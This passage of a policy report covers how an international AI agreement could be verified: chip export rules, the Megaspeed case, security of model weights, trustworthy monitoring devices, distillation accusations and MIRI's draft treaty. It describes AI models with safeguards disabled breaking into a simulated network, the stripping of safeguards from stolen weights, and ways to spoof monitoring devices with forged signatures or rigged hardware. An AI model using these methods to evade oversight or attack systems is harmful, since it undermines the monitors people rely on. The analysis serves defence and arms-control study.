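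The United States moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

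$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}.$$

That many chips could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the lowest of the proposed treaty thresholds, in about 38 days. The limit is also far below the roughly 10,000 chips at which satellite searches become unreliable, so BIS will depend heavily on what data centers know and report about their customers.

The rule adds together the chips in "linked" data centers that work as one system. It also covers a data center that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. But a customer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies and spread a training run across them. To catch that, someone would have to compare customer lists from several companies and countries and work out who really owned each customer.

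The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many users with American headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow could not recall another BIS rule written outside the bureau. The Treasury holds much of the financial intelligence Chung wanted BIS to use, but helping to write a rule doesn't mean it shares leads with BIS every day.

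### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Investigators are also looking into whether chips Megaspeed bought went to China.

Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes early warning signs about Megaspeed. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a new Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed, and Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider within four days. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data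 centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then got a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed or raised billions of dollars, and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers didn't need a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

A company registry, a bank and Nvidia each had some of the information about this case. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is under US restrictions. American rules let companies sell chips to Aivres without a license because it is in the United States.

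On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. This was his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia had complied with export law and had not found proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He also said that the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

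He also said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Nvidia's staff tried to inspect servers that were waiting in boxes, sometimes for months, and "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." Nvidia could refuse further sales, but it had no power to open the boxes. The senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, and Huang gave no figure. A headline carried with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China connected with the affair, which would be about 200,000 chips at $35,000 each. The headline doesn't show how many of them entered China and how many stayed outside it and were used remotely by Chinese customers.

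Huang had also had a relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom press reports linked to Chinese intelligence. He told the senators that he didn't believe she was a spy and had given her no sensitive information. Even if he is right, managers at a chip company are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services when the government relies on the company to vet its own customers.

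The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed. The Senate committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). House Democrats want records that might show whether officials mishandled an earlier investigation into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

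### What a treaty could reuse

The controls depend on a concentrated supply chain, which a treaty could use better than one country can. If manufacturers registered every chip at the factory and each sale updated the register, investigators could see where a missing chip had last been. The American controls began without such a register, so agencies have to reconstruct sales from invoices and shipping forms. A treaty register would have to include chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act leaves out, because China would be unlikely to accept an agreement that counted its chips but not America's. China would have to report its own production, since American customs records don't show what Huawei makes.

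Cooperation from the state under suspicion is harder to secure. Chinese customs officers and banks are well placed to know what enters China, but the government has no reason to help enforce rules meant to hold it back. It can become more cooperative, though, when refusal would lead to restrictions on Chinese companies. For years it delayed many American end-use checks. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would start restricting companies if a government blocked a check for 60 days. Beijing let more checks go ahead, and by December BIS had removed some two dozen Chinese companies from its Unverified List. Access to chips might encourage similar cooperation under a treaty, but this incentive weakens as China makes better chips of its own.

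Remote access might matter less under a treaty than it does now. Export controls depend on who is using a chip, which is easy to disguise. An agreement that required monitoring of every large cluster would cover a data center in Malaysia whether its customers were Malaysian, American or Chinese. This would work only if Malaysia joined or chip suppliers refused to sell to countries that stayed out. Small rented clusters would still be a problem, and monitors would need to see customer records that cloud companies now treat as confidential.

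Agencies can also show financial and customs evidence to outsiders more easily than most intelligence. In the California and Texas cases, prosecutors could describe shipments and payments in public without revealing a spy or an intercept. An agency with a secret tip could, like Northland, present such records instead of its source. But the records take time to collect. The California complaint came more than a year and a half after the $1 million payment it cited, long enough for a large training run to finish many times over.

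## Cyber defense agencies: protecting models, monitoring devices and evidence

Even if a treaty register recorded the location of every AI chip, the theft of a model could go undetected. A thief who copies a model gets the result of a large training run without needing the chips used to train it, and can run the copy on far fewer. National cyber agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain, already help companies keep intruders out. Under an AI agreement, they could also test the devices that monitor data centers and publicly identify who was behind a break-in.

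### Guarding the weights

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. An intruder could send them out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the laboratory capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about nine days, giving defenders a better chance of noticing it.

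Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker that a laboratory could probably stop. They considered 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
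| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Leading state services in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same services in their top-priority operations |

The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about level 3, which would not stop a determined state. This is an outsider's estimate, and better evidence is scarce. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Unauthorized use of a model is less serious than copying its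 weights, but a laboratory that can't prevent such use may also struggle to protect the weights from theft.

Level 5 is still mostly a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), whose first version appeared in May, sets out requirements for reaching it. Even a laboratory that met them all would have trouble protecting its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind its models. RAND, which has extended the five levels to cover these insights, says they are "far harder to contain" than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. No agency can protect a model whose developer has already published the weights.

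Cyber agencies know things that companies don't, such as which foreign service is preparing an attack and what tools it uses. They can also test a laboratory's defenses by breaking in with its permission. Under an agreement, a state could secretly give a restricted model to an ally and then report it stolen. Other members would need the agencies' investigators to examine the laboratory's network and judge whether there had been a real intruder.

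### A device that two rivals can trust

If China let the United States put a monitoring device in a Chinese data center, both countries would need to trust the device without relying on each other's word. China would have to worry that an American-built device contained hidden antennas, like those in UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq, or a component that could shut the data center down. The United States would have to worry that one built by Chinese engineers would report whatever Beijing wanted.

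Joint design removes some of the suspicion. Engineers from both countries would agree on every part, publish the plans, and keep the device too simple to do much besides its job. Each side also has to open finished devices and compare them with the plans, because the factory may not have followed them.

Inspectors can't use a device after destroying it to check it, so they have to choose at random which one to install and which to take apart. Suppose the United States delivers 20 copies of an important device, and China picks one at random to install and takes the other 19 apart. If the Americans had rigged two or more, China would find at least one. If they had rigged only one, there would be a 5% chance that China installed it. A state that expects serious consequences if caught probably wouldn't accept a 95% risk of detection to plant one listening device.

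This works less well for thousands of cheap sensors. If inspectors open 300 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are rigged, because

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

But 1% of 10,000 sensors is 100, which might be enough to hide a forbidden run. The system should compare many sensors with one another, so that a few false readings stand out.

Random sampling also depends on inspectors recognizing tampering. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could weaken a chip's security by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors, without adding a circuit or altering the visible layout. The two sides could reduce this danger by putting as few electronics as possible between them. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, can copy the traffic in a fiber-optic cable without any chip. The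 inspecting side could then analyze the copy on its own computer, locked in a room at the data center. Only a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, would leave the room. The host could calculate the same hash and check that nothing else went out with it.

Some checks need the model itself, which no laboratory will send abroad. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, therefore proposes small "trusted clusters" that both sides guard. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar "mutually verified data center" that would run the checks and release only the result. That report rates rules on data center computing as not verifiable today, but such a center, combined with simple monitoring hardware, could make them verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

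National cyber agencies have some of the best people for testing monitoring devices, but they also have a reason to hide the flaws they find. If the NSA discovered a flaw in a jointly designed sensor, it could report the flaw or use it to spy on Chinese laboratories. Reporting it would help protect American data centers, since they would have the same sensors and China might use the flaw to steal from them. An agency confident that nobody else had found the flaw might still keep it secret. Mixed teams that test devices in the same room would make flaws harder to hide, and so would independent testers paid for each flaw they report.

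### Accusing China of copying American models

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and often the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The developer never accesses the original model's weights, and its model imitates some of the original's skills but is not an exact copy.

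Distillation is legal in itself, and many companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

For an agreement based on compute, distillation is a problem because it needs so little. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word). If a developer trained a model with 30 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of copied answers, the total would be

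$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{10} = 1.8 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is less than a five-hundredth of the lowest proposed treaty threshold, and eight H100s could do it in about a week. But the developer would need to start from a decent model, which takes far more compute to train.

The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations". When an American company blocked one route, their software allegedly switched to another. The advisory also alleges that MiniMax tried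 to trick Anthropic's coding tool into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

These charges are specific, but the agencies have not published most of the evidence behind them. For DeepSeek, they list twelve American models and nine kinds of skill, but provide no account records, sample requests or explanation of how they know which data went into which model. The dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied these models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or misstated the period. A mismatched date helped the IAEA expose the forged Niger letters. A drafting error is much more likely here, but an accused state will point to this kind of discrepancy.

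The charge against the Chinese government is weaker. The agencies write that it "likely" knew about the copying, but don't allege that it ordered it. If an agreement required governments to stop their companies from distilling restricted models, knowing about the copying might be enough to violate it. Without such a rule, the case is a dispute about companies breaking their suppliers' terms of use.

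In July talks with the United States, before the advisory appeared, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to the scale, the evasion and the targets.

People also disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development and dismiss DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The number of tokens doesn't measure the effect. Someone would have to train the same model with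 and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies have what they'd need to do that.

### An accusation that others could check

A more convincing public accusation came in August 2025, when agencies from 13 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers for breaking into telephone companies and other networks around the world. The agencies named three Chinese companies that had supplied products and services to China's intelligence services. They published the internet addresses the hackers had used and the software flaws they had exploited.

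A telephone company in any country could search its own records for those addresses. The Dutch services said they had confirmed parts of the American findings with their own intelligence, so at least some of the evidence had more than one source. All three signatories of the distillation advisory were American, and most of the relevant records belong to American companies that compete with the accused.

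The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Americans, since hackers leave traces in many countries' networks, while distillation leaves them mostly in the logs of a few companies. An agreement could narrow the difference by letting a neutral panel see those logs. The panel could compare payment details and the timing of requests across companies, ask the accused developer for its training data, and then publish its reasoning without customers' names. China might refuse to cooperate, but refusing a specific request looks worse than rejecting a rival's general accusation.

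### AI models that break into networks

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defenses. The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research, so the test is fairly close to an attack on an AI laboratory. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

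In a test reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AI models started with a connection to a network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours at $429.

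The conditions favored the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. An error in the router's setup let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended, and one of Windows' stronger security features was off for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud services. A well-staffed laboratory would be a harder target, but at $168 an attempt, an attacker could afford to fail hundreds of times.

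RAND's levels depend on what each kind of attacker can do, so a laboratory can drop a level even if its defenses stay the same. If criminals can rent or steal hacking skills that only states used to have, defenses built for level 3 may no longer stop them. The public versions of these models have safeguards against such use, but someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model to break into another laboratory.

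There is also some evidence about the security of monitoring devices, which would inherit the weaknesses of any standard parts used to build them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on ordinary commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The office computers on which inspectors collect and compare readings may be even easier to attack, and an intruder there could alter the evidence from every data center at once.

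Defenders can use the same models. Before installing a new device, an inspectorate could run a hundred attacks against it for less than $20,000 at AISI's price per attack, and each government could do the same. It is uncertain whether this makes up for the attackers' gains. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and he expected attacks to grow. But Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. When AI models reached real systems during safety tests that summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Careful routine security would have stopped many of these intrusions, and it should be easier to maintain on a single-purpose device than on a company network.

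### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption

Four days after AISI's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming can't remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are keeping their methods secret. The flaws do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

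A monitoring device would encrypt its measurements so that outsiders could not read them, and sign them digitally to show that they came from that device and had not been changed. The device signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Normally a cheating host would have to open the device to get the secret key, and a good enclosure would show the damage. But if the signature method had a serious enough mathematical weakness, the host could calculate the secret key from the public one without opening the device. The host could then sign false reports of an idle data center while the chips trained a forbidden model.

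The two companies didn't name the affected methods, so it is unclear whether any existing signature is at risk in this way. The safe course is to build monitoring devices on the post-quantum standards from the start. The NSA warned on 2 December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, presumably to read them once they can. Measurements from a laboratory might still be sensitive in ten years, so if a device used the older methods to send them, adversaries could read them long after the device was replaced.

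*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants systems whose operators can change the cryptography quickly. For a monitoring device, this creates a new risk, because anyone who can update the software can also corrupt it. The device should accept an update only if both sides have signed it. One side could then block an urgent repair by refusing to sign, so the agreement would need a deadline for signing, after which inspectors would rely on visits and sealed meters instead.

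The companies told the American government about the flaws first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked them to pause their cryptography research, but their joint statement announced no pause. If a similar flaw affected treaty devices, Washington might know for months that signatures could be forged while Beijing still relied on them. Beijing could have the same advantage if a Chinese laboratory found the flaw first. An agreement could require members to report such flaws to one another within days. An intelligence agency would have strong reasons to resist, because the same flaw might let it read the messages of governments outside the agreement.

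### Security that also shuts out treaty partners

A laboratory that reached level 5 would be well protected against thieves but much harder for a treaty partner to check from outside. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* cites American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, a specification for enclosures that block radio waves, and NSA tests for signals that leak from electronic equipment. Such measures would also defeat the close-range sensors that might show what a building's machines are doing. Strict vetting would make it harder to recruit an agent, and an isolated network would keep out even a foreign service that only wanted to look at the job schedule.

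The distillation advisory could have a similar effect. The three agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A foreign institute that used an ordinary account to test whether a model helped with weapons might look much like a copier. It could get altered answers and draw the wrong conclusion without knowing it.

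Each government could also suspect the other of using security as an excuse for concealment. The Soviet Union made a similar objection under SALT I's Interim Agreement to the shelters over American missile silos. An agreement would have to specify which security measures are acceptable and what a state must offer in return for adopting them.

The most promising answer is to replace spying with agreed access. The host would secure its laboratory against everyone and let in a few monitoring instruments whose every output it could inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that states can't reliably learn from outside what a rival's computers are doing. If so, they would lose little by giving up spying on them. The host would gain a good deal, because a well-designed sensor can't steal the model weights, as a spy who gets in to check the job schedule could.

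The exchange works only at sites the host has declared. Agencies would still have to look for hidden data centers, which would have no sensors, though level 5 security wouldn't hide their power lines or cooling towers. Timing is a more awkward problem, because laboratories have good reasons to improve their security now, with or without an agreement, while the devices that would replace outside observation may be years away. In the meantime, the United States and China could each become less able to see what the other is doing. They could limit this loss by including rooms, cables and power connections for monitoring equipment in new high-security data centers, since adding them later would mean opening up some of their most closely guarded buildings.

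## A draft treaty against superintelligence that builds on existing intelligence services

A treaty that gave monitors agreed access to data centers would still need rules on what intelligence agencies could do and who would see their findings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains such rules. Researchers at MIRI published it in November 2025 as an example for governments to adapt. It makes the United States and China responsible for much of the checking.

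The draft would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Members would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. Permitted runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval. Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and about two years to reach $10^{24}$. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the declared facilities. The draft also restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train.

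### Two governments and a technical office

The Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, set standards for monitoring and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council above it would decide policy, set the budget and appoint the Technical Body's head. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

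Article X commits the United States and China to run separate verification efforts, each built on the country's existing intelligence agencies, rather than giving the Technical Body its own spy service. Before anyone in a member country started a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Officials from the two countries could also interview AI researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organizations.

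Most information would end up with these two governments.

| Information | Who supplies it | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters, updated every 90 days | Every member | Technical Body, then the United States and China |
| Code, data and size of runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP | The member hosting the run | Technical Body, then the United States and China |
| Findings of intelligence agencies | Members that choose to share them | Technical Body, then the United States and China |
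| Reports from whistleblowers | Individuals | Technical Body or a member. Whatever reaches the Technical Body goes on to the United States and China |
| Results of challenge inspections | Inspectors | Executive Council |

The Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, but the two countries have no matching duty to share what their own agencies find. Article IV does require a member that discovers a run above the limits to report it, but the member must also halt the run, which suggests that the duty covers only runs on its own territory. MIRI explained in a May 2026 summary that the draft encourages members to contribute to verification but does not oblige them to.

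Other members have few rights to information. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive material, and it must provide "appropriate information" when a member asks for help with a formal complaint. Members may also get summaries of the Technical Body's tests on AI models.

An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave the wider membership more power and information. It accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposed a central agency answering to a conference of all members and a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. If the agency decided that a declared training run broke the treaty, it had to give every member enough information to judge for itself. The November draft dropped the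 conference and that duty, and added the clause on American and Chinese verification.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on doing their own analysis. They also think that giving an international office enough spying capacity to reassure governments would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because any state that feared superintelligence would watch its rivals anyway. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former enemies and finds the usual analogy with nonproliferation agreements lacking. The coalition comparison suits a draft treaty in which two powers pay the regular budget and make the main decisions.

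The agencies' own computers would fall under the agreement too, since an intelligence service's data center could easily exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Article VII allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. The agencies probably wouldn't cooperate without this provision, but it would make those sites tempting places for a forbidden run.

### How the draft changes the clauses it borrows

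The draft copies the ABM Treaty's three duties on national technical means almost word for word. The ABM Treaty left the term undefined, but the draft lists satellites, aircraft, signals collection and "cyber", though not human agents. Listing "cyber" doesn't clearly give the explicit permission to hack that earlier treaties lacked, because the draft still protects only methods that international law generally accepts and doesn't say when breaking into a network would qualify.

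The draft also leaves out the ABM Treaty's exception for current construction practices. A company that had always put its cooling equipment indoors could therefore face a charge of concealment, though its accuser would have to show that the concealment was deliberate. Both changes were already in the book's version.

The whistleblower clause has less precedent. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, nothing in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's inspection system protects informants from retaliation by their own governments. They point to American laws for defectors, such as a 1949 act that let in up to a hundred a year with their immediate families. Under the draft, members must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, confidentiality agreements can't prevent reporting, and retaliation violates the treaty. The 1949 act served one country's intelligence service,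 but the draft would bind every member, so China would have to offer asylum to an American engineer who exposed an American project. The draft does not promise whistleblowers payment, which might look like a reward for betraying their countries.

The clause also conflicts with the rule on sharing. Suppose a Chinese technician tells the Technical Body about a hidden cluster in China. One paragraph of Article X requires the Technical Body to protect the technician's identity unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but another requires it to give China everything it receives. The draft doesn't specify which paragraph takes priority. Reporting anonymously would help, but the details of the report might still identify the technician. The technician would be safer going to another government, which the draft also allows.

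This is a serious flaw because the draft relies heavily on whistleblowers. An appendix rates ways for other countries to find undeclared clusters. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, it doesn't rely on satellites for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer, but it rates whistleblower programs as very useful even at 16. That rating seems optimistic, since a cluster that small might need only a handful of people. According to the appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents should take up to two years, although Article V gives members 120 days.

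Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member of that convention can demand one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The book's version required a majority of its 15-member council to vote in favor. The November draft requires both the United States and China to agree, so either can stop an inspection anywhere, including on its own territory.

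Once an inspection is approved, the host has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors no longer have to belong to the central agency, as they did in the book's version, but both the host and the state that requested the inspection must accept them. No member has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. If a satellite search flagged 55 suspicious buildings in one country, as in the earlier calculation of false alarms, inspecting them all would take nearly three years.

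The rules on violations are also based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but with shorter deadlines. An accused member has five days, instead of ten, to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

A member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence can also take such action on its own. It must try milder measures first, except in an emergency, and keep the action proportionate. The draft cites the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and the Security Council's power to authorize force, but here a single government decides. Other members, including the target if it has signed, promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

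### From a satellite picture to an inspection

Suppose Eastland, an invented member without a seat on the Council, has declared no clusters. An American satellite photographs new cooling equipment beside a desalination plant there, and analysts estimate that it could serve 15,000 H100s. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues assume that an H100 can do about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second with a low-precision number format. At that speed, the site could reach the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in

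$$\frac{10^{24}}{15{,}000 \times 10^{15}} \approx 67{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 19\ \text{hours}.$$

At the slower speed in this report's other examples, it would take about two days.

If an American satellite photographs a suspicious site, the draft treaty doesn't clearly require the United States to tell anyone. The duty in Article IV concerns training runs, which a picture of a building can't show, and the draft sets no deadline for reporting a suspicious site. American agencies might watch for weeks to learn more, or keep quiet to avoid revealing how sharp their satellite's pictures are.

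Suppose they buy a commercial image of the same equipment and send it to the Technical Body, which must pass it to China. The draft doesn't specify whether Eastland or the other members should see the image. It also doesn't define "credible" or specify whether the Technical Body may buy its own images to test the claim, as the IAEA did in Syria.

Washington can ask Eastland for an explanation or go straight to the Council for an inspection. Going straight to the Council would be much safer. The treaty sets no deadline for the Council's decision, and even if Washington waited five days for Eastland's answer and China then agreed to an inspection at once, Eastland would have another 24 hours to open the site. In those six days, 15,000 H100s could perform nearly eight times the forbidden amount of computation.

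China might regard Eastland as a friend and accept its claim that the equipment cools the desalination plant. In that case there would be no inspection. The draft contains no tie-breaker or appeal, and China wouldn't have to give its reasons.

If China agrees, officials from another member may guard the exits, but the draft doesn't explain how they would get there in time. To avoid delay, the Technical Body would keep a list of inspectors whom members had already approved. The draft doesn't limit how many of these inspectors Eastland can reject.

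Suppose the inspectors find 15,000 chips and no records of what they computed. Eastland has broken its duty to declare the cluster, but whether it trained a forbidden model is unclear. The draft presumes that unauthorized development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. It makes no such presumption about undeclared chips, so it leaves open whether the chips alone would justify an attack. The inspectors report to the Council, and the other members have no right to read the report.

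China could still block a finding against Eastland, and the United States could then act alone. It would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. The Council would review the action afterward, and the United States could vote on its own conduct. The book's version left that judgment to a majority of 15 states.

If Eastland had stayed out of the agreement, it would have no duty to admit inspectors. For such cases, a follow-up post by MIRI describes pressure that rises from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The post also acknowledges that small countries may hesitate to join because monitoring others is expensive and they have little intelligence capacity of their own. It suggests that richer members share the costs. Sharing the findings would also help, but the draft doesn't require it.

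### When the suspect is on the Council

The design works less well when the suspected country is the United States or China. An American agency that suspected a hidden cluster in China couldn't tell the Technical Body without also telling Beijing, so it would share only what it was willing to let Beijing see. The draft nearly reverses UNMOVIC's one-way rule for the two strongest governments. As a result, the Technical Body would probably receive its weakest intelligence about the countries most able to build superintelligence.

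China could also veto the inspection, because inspectors could enter an undeclared site there only if China voted to let them in. New START allowed yearly inspections of declared sites without a vote, and the draft goes further at such sites by providing for continuous monitoring. If China refused the inspection, that would at least deepen American suspicion, and Washington could threaten to leave the agreement. The two countries would then be settling the dispute through private evidence and bargaining, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did under SALT, although with far more detailed declarations to compare with their intelligence.

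If the United States and China both preferred to ignore a violation, the other members could do little beyond filing complaints, and the Council would decide how to handle those. Under the book's version, a majority could have approved an inspection in either country. But it is doubtful that either would open a secret site because eight other governments had voted for an inspection, which is the best argument for the later design.

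Some of the problems look fixable. The sharing rule could exempt whistleblowers' identities, and it could allow tips about a government to be withheld from that government. The United States and China could each have the right to inspect sites on the other's territory a few times a year without a vote. Inspections in other countries could go ahead unless both powers objected. Every member could receive a summary of the evidence before anyone used force, which would make it harder for either power to present a convenient suspicion as a proven violation.

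### Political will and published criticism

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. As of mid-2025, they judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. MIRI replied in 2026 that the will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change this quickly.

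MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole text at once. In the path it describes, the two countries would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. Next they would tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of Congress, among others, had asked for concrete proposals, and cautions that its writers are not policy experts.

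Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published two months before the draft treaty, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. It proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

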